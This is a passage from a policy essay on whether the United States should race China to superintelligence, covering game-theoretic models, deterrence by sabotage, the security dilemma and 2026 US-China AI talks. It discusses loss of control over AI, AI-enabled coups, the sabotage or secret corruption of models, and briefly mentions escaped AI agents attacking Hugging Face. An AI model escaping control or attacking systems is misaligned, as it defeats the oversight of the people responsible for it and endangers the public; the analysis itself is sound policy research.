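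The official response was more careful. On 14 September Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI, and that all countries should promote its open and inclusive development. Guo was rejecting the American framing of the issue, and he did not say how China would respond to a mutual slowdown it could verify. He did not offer to slow down either, so advocates of racing can fairly cite his statement as a rebuff. Two weeks later he called the new AI dialogue with Washington an "important pathway". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control, The Express Tribune reports.

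### Signs that would show a change

If China's leaders decided to race to superintelligence, the first sign might be in their own documents. A party text that named superintelligence as a national goal, with a budget, a deadline and an official in charge, would go well beyond the 2017 plan or AI Plus. A secret project would leave different traces. Leading researchers might stop publishing, Chinese laboratories might stop releasing their best models, companies that normally compete might pool their chips, and large data centres might appear with no customers.

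Some of these signs would be ambiguous. A company may close its models simply to charge for them, as most leading American laboratories do. If competitors pooled their chips, that would be much harder to explain as ordinary business, especially if it left their paying customers short of compute. Outsiders have misjudged rivals' weapons programmes before, and they could also miss a secret AI project.

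There could also be evidence in the other direction. Beijing could extend its AI rules from public services to the training of powerful models, or let foreign inspectors check how its largest data centres are being used. Either step would require China to give something up, so it would be more convincing than further speeches about cooperation.

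## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Several writers think the United States shouldn't race China to superintelligence even if Beijing really is trying to build it first, because racing would bring on the disasters that winning is supposed to prevent. They grant most of what advocates of racing believe, so an advocate can't answer them by pointing to China's record.

### Two assumptions and what follows from them

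Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman give the most systematic version of this argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They take two assumptions that the case for racing needs and work out what else would be true if both held. They don't estimate how near superintelligence is or how likely it is to go wrong.

One assumption is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, an idea close to Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". For that to happen, military power would have to jump suddenly, since other states could match a gradual rise or intervene before it went too far. The new systems would also have to remove a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The other assumption is that states are fairly rational, care most about their own survival, and know what superintelligence could do. Without that knowledge, they would have no reason to race.

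Now take the position of the government that is behind. It expects its rival to be able to disarm it permanently, and it has to act before the rival finishes, because afterwards no attack would work. It could try cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or even small nuclear weapons. American retaliation might be terrible, but a desperate government could hope to keep the war limited, whereas losing the race would be permanent. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. (Players risk much less than governments do, so this is only suggestive.)

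Spying doesn't remove the problem. If China can steal American research, an American project also helps China build superintelligence. The tighter laboratory security that Aschenbrenner demanded would protect the American lead, but it would also make an attack more tempting by leaving China with fewer alternatives.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and reject each:

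- China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no race to win.
- The United States might hide its progress. But the power use, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably give it away.
- China might think it could still win. But then the race is close, and the Americans have no lead to spend on safety.

They dismiss the possibility of an unaware China too quickly. Chinese leaders could be unaware today and become aware in two years, as Aschenbrenner expected, and an advocate of racing might want to finish before then. But an American crash programme could itself alert them.

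If the first country to build a powerful enough AI system would win everything, losing control of that system would also be more dangerous. A system that could defeat every rival army could also defeat the army of the country that owns it. It would also be harder to control. A sudden jump in military power probably requires AI that improves AI very quickly, and safety methods that worked on one generation might fail on the next before anyone could replace them. People who expect slow progress can worry less about this, but they also lose most of the reason to think that the first country to build such a system would win everything.

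A system that could dominate other countries would give the few people who ran it a similar advantage over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier, and that the speed and secrecy of a race would leave little time to design checks against one.

This argument doesn't apply to people who only want a larger share of the AI market, because they don't assume that the winner of the race could disarm everyone else. Of the three dangers, the prediction of war depends most on guesses about how frightened leaders would behave. Loss of control follows more directly, because it depends on the speed and power of the technology.

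### Racing with solved alignment, and without it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute many advocates' hope that technical research will make the race safe. They argue that alignment would remove only one of five possible routes to catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Alignment could prevent a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but people could still use obedient AI to seize power, start a war to stop a rival from getting it, cause one disruption after another until society collapsed, or gradually hand over so many decisions that nobody could take them back. Preventing the other four outcomes takes laws, treaties and working institutions, which can't develop as fast as laboratory research.

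Critics of racing also answer the claim that safety researchers need advanced models to study. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. A race could attract more money, some of it for safety, but competitors have a strong incentive to spend it on capability. Much safety research also tests whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

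Rendall and colleagues also warn that the United States could lose, perhaps in a contest its own policy had provoked. Americans can easily miss this danger when they assume they are ahead. The paper's authors also think AI makes war by miscalculation more likely. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both governments could enter a crisis expecting to win, and one might not know that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a crisis.

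Max Tegmark makes the strongest claim, in a passage that Mateusz quotes. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either reaches the finish. His description is right only if whoever finishes first is almost certain to lose control of the AI. If the chance were one in ten, the race would be extremely dangerous, but it would probably still have a winner. Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't depend on such a strong claim.

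*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would then build it, even at a 10 percent risk of human extinction. The same government would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building it from 20 percent to 5 percent.

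If superintelligence would be fatal whichever country built it, one country can't save itself by staying out of the race. Everyone has to stay out, so the argument against racing depends on some way of restraining the rival.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether two self-interested states could restrain each other depends partly on how they rank the outcomes. The table gives three sets of made-up scores. Each column uses a different scale, so scores can be compared only within a column.

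| What happens | The advocates' game | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, revised | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Read in the usual order, the table in *The Manhattan Trap* gives the 2 to the state that holds back while its rival races. The accompanying text requires the order shown here.)

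Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the advocates' prisoner's dilemma. They lower the score for a mutual race because of the risks, and the score for racing alone because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Racing is then no better than restraint if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race, so the revised scores don't defeat the case for racing by themselves.

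The authors also argue that cooperation brings benefits of its own, such as shared safety research, and that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they think no government is in that situation. Much of their case depends on this judgement about how governments respond to each other.

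Katzke and Futerman describe a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to hold back. Under the scores they assign to each outcome, restraint is the better choice if a state sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will hold back too. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still keep the peace. But a state that rated racing alone at 9, just below the 10 for mutual restraint, would need to be more than 50 percent confident, and one that rated it above 10 would face a prisoner's dilemma instead.

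The two sides disagree about whether winning alone is better than nobody building superintelligence. Someone who thinks an unopposed American project would probably stay under control and leave democracy intact can consistently reject both arguments that racing is self-defeating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study, shows that adding dangers such as misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

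An agreement would also need inspections that don't expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman borrow a test from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military and civilian forms apart and when a country hasn't built the technology into the rest of its economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass, since it would need enormous, visible data centres and its product wouldn't be in use yet. However, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for traditional arms control because its military and civilian forms are so alike. They propose that leading states and companies instead form a cartel to make military AI recognisable.

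### Threatening sabotage

Perhaps states could restrain each other by threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) describes a form of deterrence called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. If one state made a bid for dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. Knowing this, no state would try. Co-authors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had both publicly warned about China.

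Hendrycks and colleagues model MAIM on mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear superpower dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, rivals threaten a project earlier, before its owner can use the result. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out a ladder of possible measures, from cyberattacks and the secret corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might be enough to make countries police themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, and aren't calling for attacks.

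MAIM relies on the threat of the preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. If both governments expect sabotage, neither starts the race and no attack occurs. Whether that is plausible depends on three practical questions.

A rival may be unable to tell whether a state is making a bid for AI dominance. A giant data centre is easy to find, but its purpose is harder to determine, and important progress can come from a better algorithm, which satellites can't detect. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear forbidden act, whereas with AI somebody has to decide which training run counts as a bid for dominance, and the answer changes as chips and algorithms improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes that its opponent is training its most advanced system there.

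They expect sabotage under MAIM to slow AI development for a time but not stop it. They note that even in recent wars, states with strong cyber forces have seldom done severe, precisely targeted damage. Laboratories would strengthen their defences and might use AI to repair their own software. An attack on one building also cannot stop the spread of better algorithms and chips. "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, is another critique of MAIM.

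Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are not wholly consistent about how easily rivals could disrupt a leading country's AI development. When they argue that such a country would struggle to pull far ahead, they say it can't currently prevent sabotage or missile strikes, either of which could plausibly halt work at a data centre almost at once. But when they assess MAIM, they doubt that cyberattacks would do enough damage. The two passages are consistent only if the threat comes mainly from missiles.

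Deterrence could escalate to nuclear war. If hacking fails, only the threat of missiles remains, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Deterrence also depends on both countries believing in it. A leader who had never taken superintelligence seriously might not expect an attack, and might treat a strike on a data centre as an unprovoked act of war. But a race also raises the risk of nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim to know which is worse. They would view deterrence more favourably if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close.

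MAIM also works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose nearly the opposite. They agree that an all-out race endangers the United States, but they want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. If the industry became that resilient, China would gain less by attacking but would also lose its means of stopping an American bid for dominance, so a government can't rely fully on both strategies.

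### Would anyone really attack?

Governments may be less willing to start a war over AI than the trap suggests. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity". They cite a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. They add that an attack might not destroy the programme and that leaders with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

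This considerably weakens the argument about war, but part of it also weakens the case for racing. If Chinese leaders think superintelligence is science fiction, they won't bomb American data centres over it, but they won't race to build it either, so Premise 1 fails. Fear of American nuclear weapons better supports the case for racing, because it could deter China from attacking even if China were racing in earnest.

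That restraint would be weakest near the end of the race. Rendall and colleagues think a government that could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposal to pause for six months at that stage, because the pause would also give China six months to attack when it had the most reason to.

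The political scientist James Fearon doubts there would be so much to fear. He argues in the RAND collection that AI would give no state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, or a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect vital systems from outside networks. According to Kreps and colleagues' editors, he believes a country with an enormous lead in AI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear power.

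If Fearon is right, China has much less reason to attack an American project. But China also couldn't use superintelligence to disarm the United States, so coming second would be harmful without being fatal, and the strong form of premise 3 would fail. Fearon worries more about AI helping small groups build weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves, and a lead over China gives little protection against either. His argument also doesn't address loss of control.

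Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon discounts superintelligence because nobody can yet conceive of it. They note that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. They compare people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This uncertainty is a good reason not to rely on Fearon's confidence, but it also means that no advocate can promise that an American superintelligence would disarm China.

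Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that stability depends on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still start a war. Katzke and Futerman show the danger of racing if a decisive advantage is possible. Mateusz argues that even if it isn't, the race could leave both countries in something like the Cold War, with proxy conflicts and more dangerous weapons. His case is weaker, because a country might still gain from a lead that fell short of domination.

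### Could speed make relations safer?

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same RAND collection, thinks the most dangerous time is the long wait for AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. Getting through that period quickly, and visibly enough for others to follow, would leave fewer chances for a mistaken attack. She imagines AGI helping leaders predict how a blockade or sanctions would affect a crisis. If rival governments used similar forecasting methods, they might misread each other less often.

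Kreps challenges the trap by denying that speed must make a rival more afraid. But under Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, better information could make an attack more likely, because it could show a government that its rival really is a month from disarming it. Kreps's argument works best if AGI brings no decisive advantage, and in that case the rival-threat argument loses its main reason for hurry.

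Kreps's support for speed also depends on openness, which racers have reason to avoid. She assumes that governments and companies can follow each other's progress through published tests, computing use and similar signs. She admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals more than its rival. Miles Brundage, in the next chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, reports that companies under competitive pressure are already cutting corners on safety and security. Kreps wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as "a secret weapon for whoever gets there first". Advocates who want the United States to reach AGI first, with secure laboratories and a lead that China can't close, can cite her support for speed only if they leave out the openness that was meant to make it safe.

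## How fear of a rival produces an arms race

Two governments that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race that neither wanted, because each is responding to the other. Once the race has begun, each can truthfully say that the other is racing. Rival-threat arguments usually leave out this interaction and treat the rival's aims as a fixed fact to which the home state must respond.

### The security dilemma

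The political scientist John Herz named this problem the *security dilemma* in a 1950 article. Groups with no authority above them have to worry that others will attack them, so they gather power to protect themselves. That makes their neighbours less secure, so the neighbours prepare for the worst, which gives the first group a new reason to worry. In Herz's account, uncertainty about what others intend is enough to drive this cycle, even if nobody is greedy.

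Defensive steps can look offensive because they change what a country could do next. If a nuclear power builds a missile shield, its citizens may see it as protection, but its rival will notice that the country could now strike first and survive the retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such shields by treaty in 1972, largely for this reason.

Robert Jervis worked out in 1978 when the dilemma is severe. He asked whether attacking is easier than defending, because if it is, a state may be safest when it strikes first, and even a small lead is frightening. He also asked whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can buy only the defensive kind and so show that it is peaceful. Together the two tests give four situations:

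| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't tell them apart | The most dangerous case | Fear remains, but each state can protect itself without threatening others much |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | Peaceful states can identify themselves, but an aggressor is dangerous | The safest case |

Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own power grid or break into someone else's, and the data centre running it looks the same from outside either way. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, call this difficulty the "dead zone" for arms control. Some steps are easier to interpret. A government that let foreign experts watch its safety tests would reveal something about its priorities, though it might also reveal how good its models are.

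It is much less certain whether AI favours attack. Rendall and colleagues collect warnings that it could help attackers invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers on which nuclear deterrence depends. They also mention that AGI might make nuclear weapons easier to protect in some respects. But leaders act on what they believe, and anyone who accepts the strong form of premise 3 already believes that AI belongs in the most dangerous cell of Jervis's table.

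Many Americans see export controls as a defensive measure that keeps a dangerous technology away from a dictatorship, but in Beijing the controls can look like an attempt to keep China permanently weak. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris for 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the team playing the United States had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The American team presumably had not intended this, though a judgement made in a game is weak evidence of what Beijing would really do.

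### Does restraint calm a rival or tempt it?

In a 1976 book, Jervis described two opposite views of what makes rivals dangerous. In the *spiral model*, both sides mainly want security, and threats make a frightened rival more afraid. The usual example is Europe before 1914. In the *deterrence model*, the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so concessions encourage it. The usual example is the Munich agreement of September 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. He occupied Prague six months later.

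Chris Brose's claim that China will not stop fits the deterrence model, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that talk of a race could create one fits the spiral model. The two models imply almost exactly opposite policies, because racing provokes the threat it is meant to meet if the spiral model is right, while holding back provokes that threat if the deterrence model is right.

A large Chinese build-up wouldn't show whether China was frightened or ambitious, because either motive would lead it to build data centres. How a rival responds when the other side changes its behaviour is more useful evidence. A frightened rival should relax somewhat when the other side gives up something valuable, and arm faster when it feels a new threat. An ambitious rival should accept the concession and ask for another, but back down when it meets firm resistance.

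The timing also fits the spiral model. The Lancaster University study found that Chinese military writing on AI increased sharply after the Pentagon announced its Third Offset strategy. But AlphaGo appeared in the same period, and it would have drawn the Chinese military's attention to AI even without any fear of the United States.

A state may refuse inspections to hide its weakness, but refusal looks like a sign of ambition, since a state that wants only safety should welcome a look inside its rival's programme. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. The flights would have revealed, among other things, how few long-range bombers it had.

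Jervis observed that leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume that the rival knows it too. When the rival arms anyway, they conclude that it must be planning an attack. An American official who sees chip controls as purely defensive is likely to make this mistake about China's response to them, and a Chinese official who sees his country's army as defensive could make it about the American response.

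The sensible way for the home state to test its rival is to make a limited concession. The concession has to be small enough that the home state could survive having misjudged its rival, but substantial enough that a government planning to cheat would be reluctant to match it. A speech about peaceful intentions would be too easy to match, and stopping all frontier development, alone and without inspections, would be too dangerous if the strong form of premise 3 is true.

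### How much trust does restraint need?

Whether a government races depends heavily on what it believes about its rival, as a simple game shows. Suppose a government scores 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. The scores are made up, but they are ordered so that joint restraint is best and being left behind is worst. *The Manhattan Trap* describes this kind of situation as a trust dilemma.

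Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. The expected score is 4*q* for restraint and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, for racing. Restraint is at least as good when 4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, which means *q* is at least two thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60 percent should race, although it would much prefer that neither side did.

If the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better whether the rival holds back (5 instead of 4) or races (2 instead of 0), so no amount of trust can justify restraint. The trust required increases gradually before that point. At a score of 3.5, the government needs to be 80 percent confident that the rival will hold back, and at 4 it needs to be certain.

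The prize for winning can grow without any change in the technology if a government comes to believe that its rival is so dangerous that defeating it for good would be better than living beside it in peace. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes a writer with a similar view as saying, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Rival-threat arguments tend to make it seem less likely that the rival will hold back, while also making winning alone seem more valuable.

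The two beliefs need different remedies. Inspections and frank talks can persuade a government that its rival is holding back, and if the prize is 3, that is enough for it to hold back too. If the prize is 5, the government would see the same evidence as a chance to win. Restraint would then be worthwhile only if racing carried a penalty or the government expected less from winning.

Mistaken beliefs can be enough to start the race. Suppose both governments have the first set of scores, but each thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other has the second set. A government with the second set always races, so each puts the chance that its rival will hold back at 60 percent at most. That is below two thirds, so both race. Each ends up with 2 when it could have had 4, and neither discovers its mistake, because a hostile rival would also have raced.

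### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a more detailed version of this game for RAND. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less effort to reduce risk. Exactly one will build AGI. Each has an even chance of being first if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, it is more likely to be first. Whenever either country accelerates, both incur a shared penalty, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war.

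Coming first is worth *A*, coming second is worth *B*, the slower country wins with probability *x*, and the shared cost is *c*. Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a *coordination game* with two stable outcomes, one in which both countries go slowly and one in which both race.

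For example, suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the slower country has a one-in-four chance of winning. A country that accelerates alone then gains 2, a quarter of the difference between first and second place. If the shared cost is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 3, they are in a coordination game, and a country should go slowly if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will too (the gain of 2 divided by the cost of 3).

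The paper states the condition under which the race would be a prisoner's dilemma but, despite its title, doesn't establish that the race is one. Advocates and critics of racing disagree about whether the condition holds. Someone who thinks that coming second would mean subjugation will set *B* very low, which widens the gap and pushes the game towards a prisoner's dilemma. Taking loss of control seriously raises *c*, which has the opposite effect. Abraham and colleagues expect the incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries build ways to coordinate on a shared understanding of the risks.

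If a rival has already accelerated, a country in this model always does better by accelerating too. The reason is an assumption: the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so the second to speed up adds no danger. That seems too generous to racing. A second hasty project is another chance for something to go wrong, and each project puts pressure on the other to take more risks. (Other models treat the level of safety as a choice and study this pressure directly.)

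Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and see the risks and rewards in the same way. This makes the mathematics manageable, but it leaves out the mistaken fear that drives the security dilemma. In their model somebody always builds AGI, so restraint means building it more carefully, and the model can't represent the outcome that Katzke and Futerman most want, in which nobody builds superintelligence.

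In a longer version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and they earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. The temptation to accelerate for the final prize carries less weight when AGI is further off. At a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, it has one ninth of the weight it has at 50 percent. Each country can also threaten to race forever if the other cheats. When AGI is distant enough, that threat can sustain cooperation, as long as both countries earn more in the meantime by going slowly together than by racing together.

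The threat works only if a country can detect cheating and has time to respond, and that time shrinks as AGI gets closer. A widespread belief that AGI is two years away could therefore damage cooperation even if it were wrong. Aschenbrenner proposes to open negotiations when AGI seems that close, which would be an awkward time to start.

### Four mistakes about rivals

The history of weapons programmes contains serious errors in both directions.

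The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938 and Germany had excellent physicists. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, and their scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were.

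Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the work at Los Alamos because he thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb. When he heard in late 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he was gone by the end of the year. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. In 1985, he recalled that some colleagues had stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, and others because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. An American superintelligence programme might likewise continue for new reasons after its leaders learned that China wasn't trying to build superintelligence.

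The *missile gap* was an American overestimate of Soviet missile numbers. In August 1958, less than a year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev contributed to the error by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Later evidence indicated that there were four, when the United States already had dozens of intercontinental missiles.

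Kennedy's government kept expanding the American force, which reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded too, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, so the gap imagined in 1960 now existed. This is close to what the spiral model predicts, although the American build-up wasn't the only cause, since Soviet leaders had also been humiliated in the Cuban missile crisis. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that for much of the 1960s the intelligence agencies had made the opposite mistake from 1960, forecasting fewer missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build.

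The CIA also underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, but on 20 September the CIA was still reporting that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably by mid-1953. Soviet scientists had help from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who passed them details of the American plutonium bomb. Their first device closely copied it. Stealing AI models could similarly help a rival catch up sooner than expected. In January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb.

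Biological weapons are the best historical example for advocates of racing. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972, and within about two years it had created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did secret weapons research. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

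The United States gave up its biological weapons while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. The case weakens Katzke and Futerman's assumption that a huge secret project would be hard to hide, although a biological laboratory is easier to hide than a data centre because it needs far less electricity. But the case doesn't fit the deterrence model perfectly. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme. If he was typical, the Soviet programme grew partly out of fear. The treaty had no inspectors who might have corrected either side's beliefs.

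The United States survived being deceived for so long because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and because biological weapons gave nobody a decisive advantage. If superintelligence would give its owner such an advantage, being deceived again could be fatal. This is a good reason not to rely on an unverified Chinese promise, but it doesn't justify assuming the worst, since that assumption produced the missile gap.

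Four famous cases can't show which kind of error is more common, but they suggest that American governments learned the truth from evidence the rival couldn't easily control, such as satellite photographs, captured papers and defectors. Today's satellite images can show where a data centre is but not what is being trained there, so governments may need to allow each other closer inspection than they did in the Cold War.

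### Reassurance between Washington and Beijing in 2026

Trump and Xi began to set up some ways for their governments to reassure each other when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. According to the Chinese account of the talks, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that their countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would meet again by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents.

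The channel is meant to prevent misunderstanding, which is the source of danger in the spiral model. If a swarm of American AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese bank or power company, Beijing might easily mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. A government whose agents had escaped might also be too embarrassed to call, or worry about revealing how capable they were.

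The US government wanted to limit the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Bessent was more ambitious in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would make both countries' models safer without requiring either to slow down, though a government might hesitate to explain its best tests to a rival.

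Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day, Trump publicly rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human control of military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

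According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, which Rediff (2026) quotes, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't mention military operations. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, did put their names to a joint declaration that day that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", so they were evidently able to agree on a text when they wanted one.

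Bessent's descriptions leave the scope uncertain. In the same interview he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. If the rule covers only major actions, an officer could order an attack and let a swarm of drones choose every target. Even if it covers every decision, a human with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but has little control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations.

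Neither government can check that the other is keeping this promise, since an army could remove the requirement for human approval by changing its software. The promise still has some value because neither president wants a machine to start a war for him. In a crisis, however, the fear of being too slow could outweigh that shared interest. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching nuclear weapons if the country's leaders were killed, and warn that automation might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground.

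On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that the agreement on human control had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He may be right that the two policies are compatible, but by Jervis's reasoning Beijing will learn more from the new controls than from the promise of human control, because American companies lose sales under the controls, while nobody has so far had to give up anything for the promise.

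## Models of how competition reduces safety

Premise 6 of the rival-threat argument is that speed reduces safety less than losing would. Nobody can measure in advance how much safety speed would sacrifice, but economists, political scientists and philosophers have modelled what that loss depends on. RAND's game gave each country only two speeds, so it couldn't show how far rivals might push each other. Most of the models below let competitors decide how much safety to give up.

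### The race to the precipice

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *μ*, drawn at random with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
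3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

The number *μ* sets how much capability (talent and resources) matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* is 0.1, a team gains ten times as much from dropping every precaution as from the largest possible advantage in capability. If *μ* is 10, the team gains comparatively little from dropping precautions, so it has less reason to do so.

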